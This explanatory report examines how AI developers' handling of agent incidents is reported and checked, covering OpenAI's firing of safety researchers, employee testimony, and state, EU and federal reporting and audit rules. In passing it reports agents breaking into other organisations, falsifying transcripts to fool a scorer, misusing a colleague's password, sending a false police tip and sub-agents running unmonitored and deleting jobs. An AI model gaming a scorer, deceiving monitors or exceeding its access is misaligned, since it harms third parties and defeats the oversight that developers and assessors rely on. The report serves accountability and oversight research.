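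OpenAI released former staff from these terms and published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The policy provides an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. In the same year, Anthropic committed to giving staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its main safety policy, and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. SB 53 has since required both companies to provide an anonymous channel. These policies mainly cover complaints to the company or the government. They give less guidance to employees who work with outside assessors every day and must decide how much to tell them, an issue that became important in October 2026.

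### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not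 dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agrees with the researchers' recommendations. OpenAI has not disclosed what information it says they mishandled.

The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR report the reasons each says OpenAI gave:

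- Korbak says the company objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job.
- Balesni says the company complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of intellectual property, which Balesni denies.
- Wang says the reason was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and Wang says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked.

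Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni was in contact with people outside OpenAI about an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes.

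OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR, but Korbak says such communication was the only reason OpenAI gave. METR declined to comment. Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the break-in. The setting does not show that anyone shared a secret, since many people use it for privacy, but a company could reasonably worry that it could not later check what its staff had told an investigator.

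The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, and Wang confirms that she opened an email she should not have seen. But the company could have given each former employee a written reason. It could also have its Safety and Security Committee examine the evidence and publish a finding on whether any of the violations were ordinary contact with assessors.

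Earlier disputes at OpenAI followed a similar course. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo about weak security before OpenAI dismissed him for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner says the document he allegedly leaked contained nothing confidential. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in this position can prove retaliation. SB 53 makes it easier, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. The law would probably not have covered Korbak's or Balesni's conversations with METR, because METR is not one of the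 recipients to whom reports are protected.

### The effect on other employees

The three researchers worried that their dismissal would make former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders, and that OpenAI would use it to end METR's work or restrict assessors. They asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Rep. Casar, asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and whether the company had dismissed others for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They noted that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

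OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the four assessors it announced on 16 November. The fear of tighter restrictions has more support, since OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may freely talk to. Employees also still talk to journalists. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) relays an Axios report in which at least 24 sources said that researchers can't control the most advanced models. However, nobody can count the people who decided to keep quiet, and a company that frightens staff away from assessors may lead them to talk to reporters instead.

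### How much weight testimony can bear

Testimony can settle whether a developer concealed an incident. If an employee produces a message in which a manager orders staff to leave a known incident out of a report, that shows the report was dishonest, even without a statistical estimate of the monitor's sensitivity. Without such a document, the value of testimony depends largely on how specific it is. An assessor can check whether a particular monitor was off on a particular date much more easily than whether executives take safety seriously.

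The people who speak are also self-selected. The 24 sources are too many for one person with a grudge to have invented the story, but employees who thought the models were under control had less reason to call a reporter. Readers cannot tell how many of the 24 saw the evidence themselves and how many heard about it from each other.

Confidentiality makes corroboration harder still. Platformer complained in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the people behind the 2024 open letter offered few details. The signatories were objecting to agreements that stopped them from giving any, so the lack of detail was poor evidence that they had nothing to tell, but it left readers unable to judge their claims.

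Silence from employees is also evidence, though its strength varies. The table gives the chance that at least one employee reports a serious monitoring failure that the developer has concealed, assuming each employee decides independently whether to report it.

| Employees who know | 10% chance that each reports it | 5% chance | 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 33% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 10% |
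| 2 | 19% | 10% | 4% |

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that such a failure exists, and nobody comes forward. If 20 employees would know and each would have a 10% chance of reporting it, the outsider's estimate should fall to about 5%. If only two would know and each would have a 2% chance, it should fall only to about 29%. These calculations assume that employees decide independently, but in practice they don't, because one alarming dismissal can discourage everyone at once.

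Fewer people are likely to witness misbehaviour as agents do more of the work. If one agent writes code, another reviews it and a third reads the monitor's flags, it may be that no employee sees anything wrong. Anthropic's staff noticed its unmonitored sub-agents only because one of them deleted jobs. Employees can still testify about decisions people make, such as whom to inform or what to publish, but their testimony will become a less reliable guide to how often agents misbehave.

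### The risk to trade secrets

Companies can object that an open channel gives employees an excuse to leak trade secrets, and that a company can't undo a leak if the allegation turns out to be wrong. Leaks can also harm safety work. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a press report about OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the report undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

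Since 2016, US trade secret law has given immunity to people who confidentially reveal a secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal, which the public can't read. An employee can therefore ask a lawyer what is safe to disclose before approaching a regulator, and the lawyer can remove irrelevant details. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangerous conduct that breaks no law.

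Employees could also speak to embedded assessors with little risk of a leak, because the assessors have signed confidentiality agreements and the developer already trusts them with some of its secrets. A developer could state in writing that any employee may speak to named assessors about a safety concern without asking permission or telling a manager. The assessors would still need the developer's consent to publish confidential details, but they could check an employee's claim against the records without the developer learning who made it.

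## What law and company policy require to be reported and checked

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary. Several laws now require AI developers to report incidents, but mainly those involving catastrophic harm or risk. As of December 2026, no AI law in force in the United States or the European Union clearly requires a developer to report an agent that misuses a colleague's password during internal use. None of these laws yet provides for routine independent checks of what developers report about such cases.

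### California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

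- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anybody has been harmed. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to the bill limited some of the categories to actual harm. Anthropic probably had no duty to report its models' break-ins at other organisations, because nobody was hurt and the models do not appear to have been deceiving Anthropic. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify either. The Hugging Face incident comes closer to qualifying, because agents falsified transcripts to fool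 a scorer they expected to read them, and the test was of hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI would make the initial judgement about whether this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it never starts for incidents that go undiscovered because the developer doesn't search its transcripts. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident about seven months after it happened. Even if the incident had qualified, a report two weeks after discovery would have been on time.

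Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a report on internal agents, but it does not explicitly require the summary to include the share of runs monitored, the monitor's sensitivity or the number of cases found. Developers file the summaries through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the public has no right to see them. Members of the public can use the same portal to report critical safety incidents, so an organisation that an agent has attacked can report the incident without waiting for the developer.

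The public will get only yearly totals of critical safety incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. The report must be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn that there were, for example, three incidents, but not whose models caused them.

The maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's reporting rules or its ban on misleading statements is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. That is too little to change a large company's decision. In the earlier example, concealing a $20 million incident was profitable if the chance of exposure was below 20%. Adding a $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 19.8%.

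No independent person has to check any of these documents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but concludes that California needs stronger outside assessment and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

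### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one after they know enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. It also requires confidential summaries of risk from internal use every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule. An earlier version required outside audits, but the final one does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. That office might be able to specify what the summaries must contain.

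In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting on 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor then judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section, assesses the developer's internal controls and signs the result.

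That section covers the developer's published safety framework, its summaries of risk from internal use and its duty not to mislead. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor can check whether the company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents but does not have to check whether it reported them all. Yet Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires audits of incident reporting.

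The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who reports serious failings may still lose the next year's contract. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days and may redact it to protect, for example, trade secrets or security. State officials are entitled only to the redacted version.

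| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice |
| Independent check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | External tests of models, with exceptions |
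| Maximum fine | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In September 2026 California passed two further laws, which create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). De Boer writes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the laws do not yet require any model to be audited, and that the registry does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029. By then, Illinois developers will have needed auditors for a year.

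### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

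A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The Code sets deadlines for a first report: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer must later explain the root cause. A break-in by an agent fits the Code's categories much better than California's, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody dies.

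It is less clear whether these duties cover internal use. The Act does not apply to testing a model before its release, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased model being tested. A recital, which guides interpretation, exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer could therefore argue that an unreleased model's misconduct is outside the Act, and the AI Office could disagree, both with good reason.

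The Code also requires developers to have independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, including loss of control. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already shown to be acceptable. It is also exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Because there are so few competent evaluators, this second exemption may matter a good deal. The tests cover what a model can do and tends to do, so an evaluator could complete them without reading any transcripts from internal use.

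The AI Office has more power than these laws give officials in any of the three American states. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It could also fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion $600 million. With that fine added to the $100 million cost of exposure in the example, concealment would be worthwhile only if the chance of exposure were below about 3%.

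### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Members of Congress have put forward three major AI proposals and Anthropic has written a fourth, but none is law. Transformer compares the three from Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They are Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had been circulating its text in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web describes that text in *Anthropic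 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| | Evaluators | What the government could compel | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations set up under the new regulator | Could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations set up under the new regulator | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Stronger ones remain |
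| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Stronger ones remain |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who need no licence | Could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some; Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording |

For checking reports on internal agents, access to logs matters more than the power to block a model. The SAFE AI Act draft is the most promising because an evaluator working inside a company can ask about last week's monitoring records and notice if the company doesn't answer. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, gives officials strong leverage, because they could refuse approval until they had seen the transcripts they wanted. But they would have no leverage over a model that the developer never released.

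Using government evaluators would also stop companies from choosing who evaluates them and, if public money paid the evaluators, from influencing them financially. Anthropic's bill does much less to prevent either. Without licences, nobody could disqualify an evaluator who was consistently too lenient. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

Officials can read trade secrets without publishing them, which answers much of the confidentiality objection. A law would still have to specify what officials may tell the public. If the law copied California's rules on internal-use summaries, the government might know which company had the worst monitoring without that company's customers knowing.

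The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent such actions, but it could also make them less willing to disclose the ones that victims have not noticed. The evaluators would partly counteract this by making such actions more likely to be discovered. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

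### What companies' own frameworks promise

California, New York and Illinois all hold large developers accountable for breaking their own safety frameworks, so what those frameworks promise matters a great deal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

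Checks on the companies were among the frameworks' weak points. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and independent oversight of safety decisions was largely absent. Many important commitments depended on phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company would have third parties evaluate a model if it thought the release warranted this and if suitable testing was available and feasible. These conditions would make it hard for an auditor to find OpenAI in breach.

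The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, and a company may do more than it has promised. OpenAI's framework did not require it to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. The criteria also involve judgement, and SaferAI, which produced the study, helped develop the standard it applied.

Anthropic has changed its framework since the study. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company promised a third-party review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its main procedures. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, it introduced regular risk reports and promised outside review of them in certain circumstances, by reviewers who would see few or no redactions. This gives outsiders more access to the evidence, but Anthropic wrote the conditions and can rewrite them. Stelling and colleagues had already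 found that some companies weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification.

### Whether access should be compulsory

The best argument for making access mandatory is that a company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient. In METR's four-company assessment, a participant could have left without any public record that it had taken part. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, by the campaign group secureainow, argues that Congress should start by "requiring what METR had to ask for". It compares AI with nuclear power, where the United States gave an independent body the authority to inspect working plants. Mandatory access would also cover developers that have never invited outside assessors, which may include those with the most to hide.

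Opponents worry that audits will become a formality, and Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, list this among the most urgent problems to solve. Gujarat's pollution audits were compulsory for years while auditors falsely passed 29% of readings, so a legal duty to audit does not ensure accurate results. An auditor of an AI company could similarly confirm each year that the company has a monitoring policy without checking how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. Random re-checks of auditors' work and payment from a central fund reduced false reporting in Gujarat, but no American state has required either for AI audits.

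AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write a particular monitoring technique into law, but a weaker argument against requiring developers to keep transcripts, publish coverage figures and let an assessor draw a random sample, since these measures would remain useful even if the models changed completely.

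Finding qualified auditors is a harder problem. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that Illinois requires. Requiring yearly audits of every large developer could bring in poor auditors or tie up the few good ones in routine work. Legislators could reduce the burden by starting with serious incidents and the largest companies. Setting a firm start date would also give people a reason to train as auditors, because they could expect to find work.

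Forcing companies to disclose information may also make them less candid. Employees who expect an inspector to read their messages may stop writing down doubts, and lawyers may hand over only what the law strictly requires. METR's access at Anthropic is already broader in some respects than an Illinois auditor's will be. But this risk applies mainly to what people write. Agents produce transcripts automatically, and a developer can't make them vaguer without making its own monitoring worse. It could delete them sooner, so a law would need to set a minimum period for keeping them. To encourage employees to stay candid, legislators could restrict how others use their messages and interviews.

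### The comparison with air accident investigation

Aviation combines compulsory access with such restrictions. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for air accident investigation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter premises, inspect records and issue subpoenas. The table compares the NTSB's position with that of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

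| | US air accident | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The operator must notify the NTSB immediately | OpenAI invited the assessors |
| Evidence | The operator must preserve wreckage and records, and the NTSB can demand more | OpenAI compiled the transcripts and withheld the main model |
| Questions | The NTSB decides | OpenAI and the assessors agreed on seven |
| Funding | Public money | No fee, but computing credit from OpenAI |
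| Publication | The NTSB publishes its own findings | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Lawsuits | Courts may not admit the NTSB's report in a suit for damages | No special protection |

The protection in court is limited, because a victim's lawyers can still use the facts behind the report. The NTSB also cannot publish a cockpit voice recording, but it can release the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI law could similarly protect an investigator's analysis and staff interviews, while still letting victims prove that an agent stole their data.

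Investigators also need the company's knowledge. The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers contribute technical staff but bars their lawyers and insurers, and it writes the final report itself. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's engineers could have helped interpret the transcripts without OpenAI deciding which dates to examine.

The comparison with plane crash investigations is weakest at the start, because a crash is hard to hide, while an agent's misbehaviour inside a company may have no witnesses. Even an AI investigation board with all the NTSB's powers would depend on someone finding the incident and reporting it.

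Aviation has partly solved the problem of getting people to report events that nobody else would notice. NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and others report near-misses, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within 10 days. A similar offer to AI developers would make reporting less risky for them and might bring in many more cases. The reports would still not show how often agents misbehave, because reporting would remain voluntary, as it is in NASA's system.
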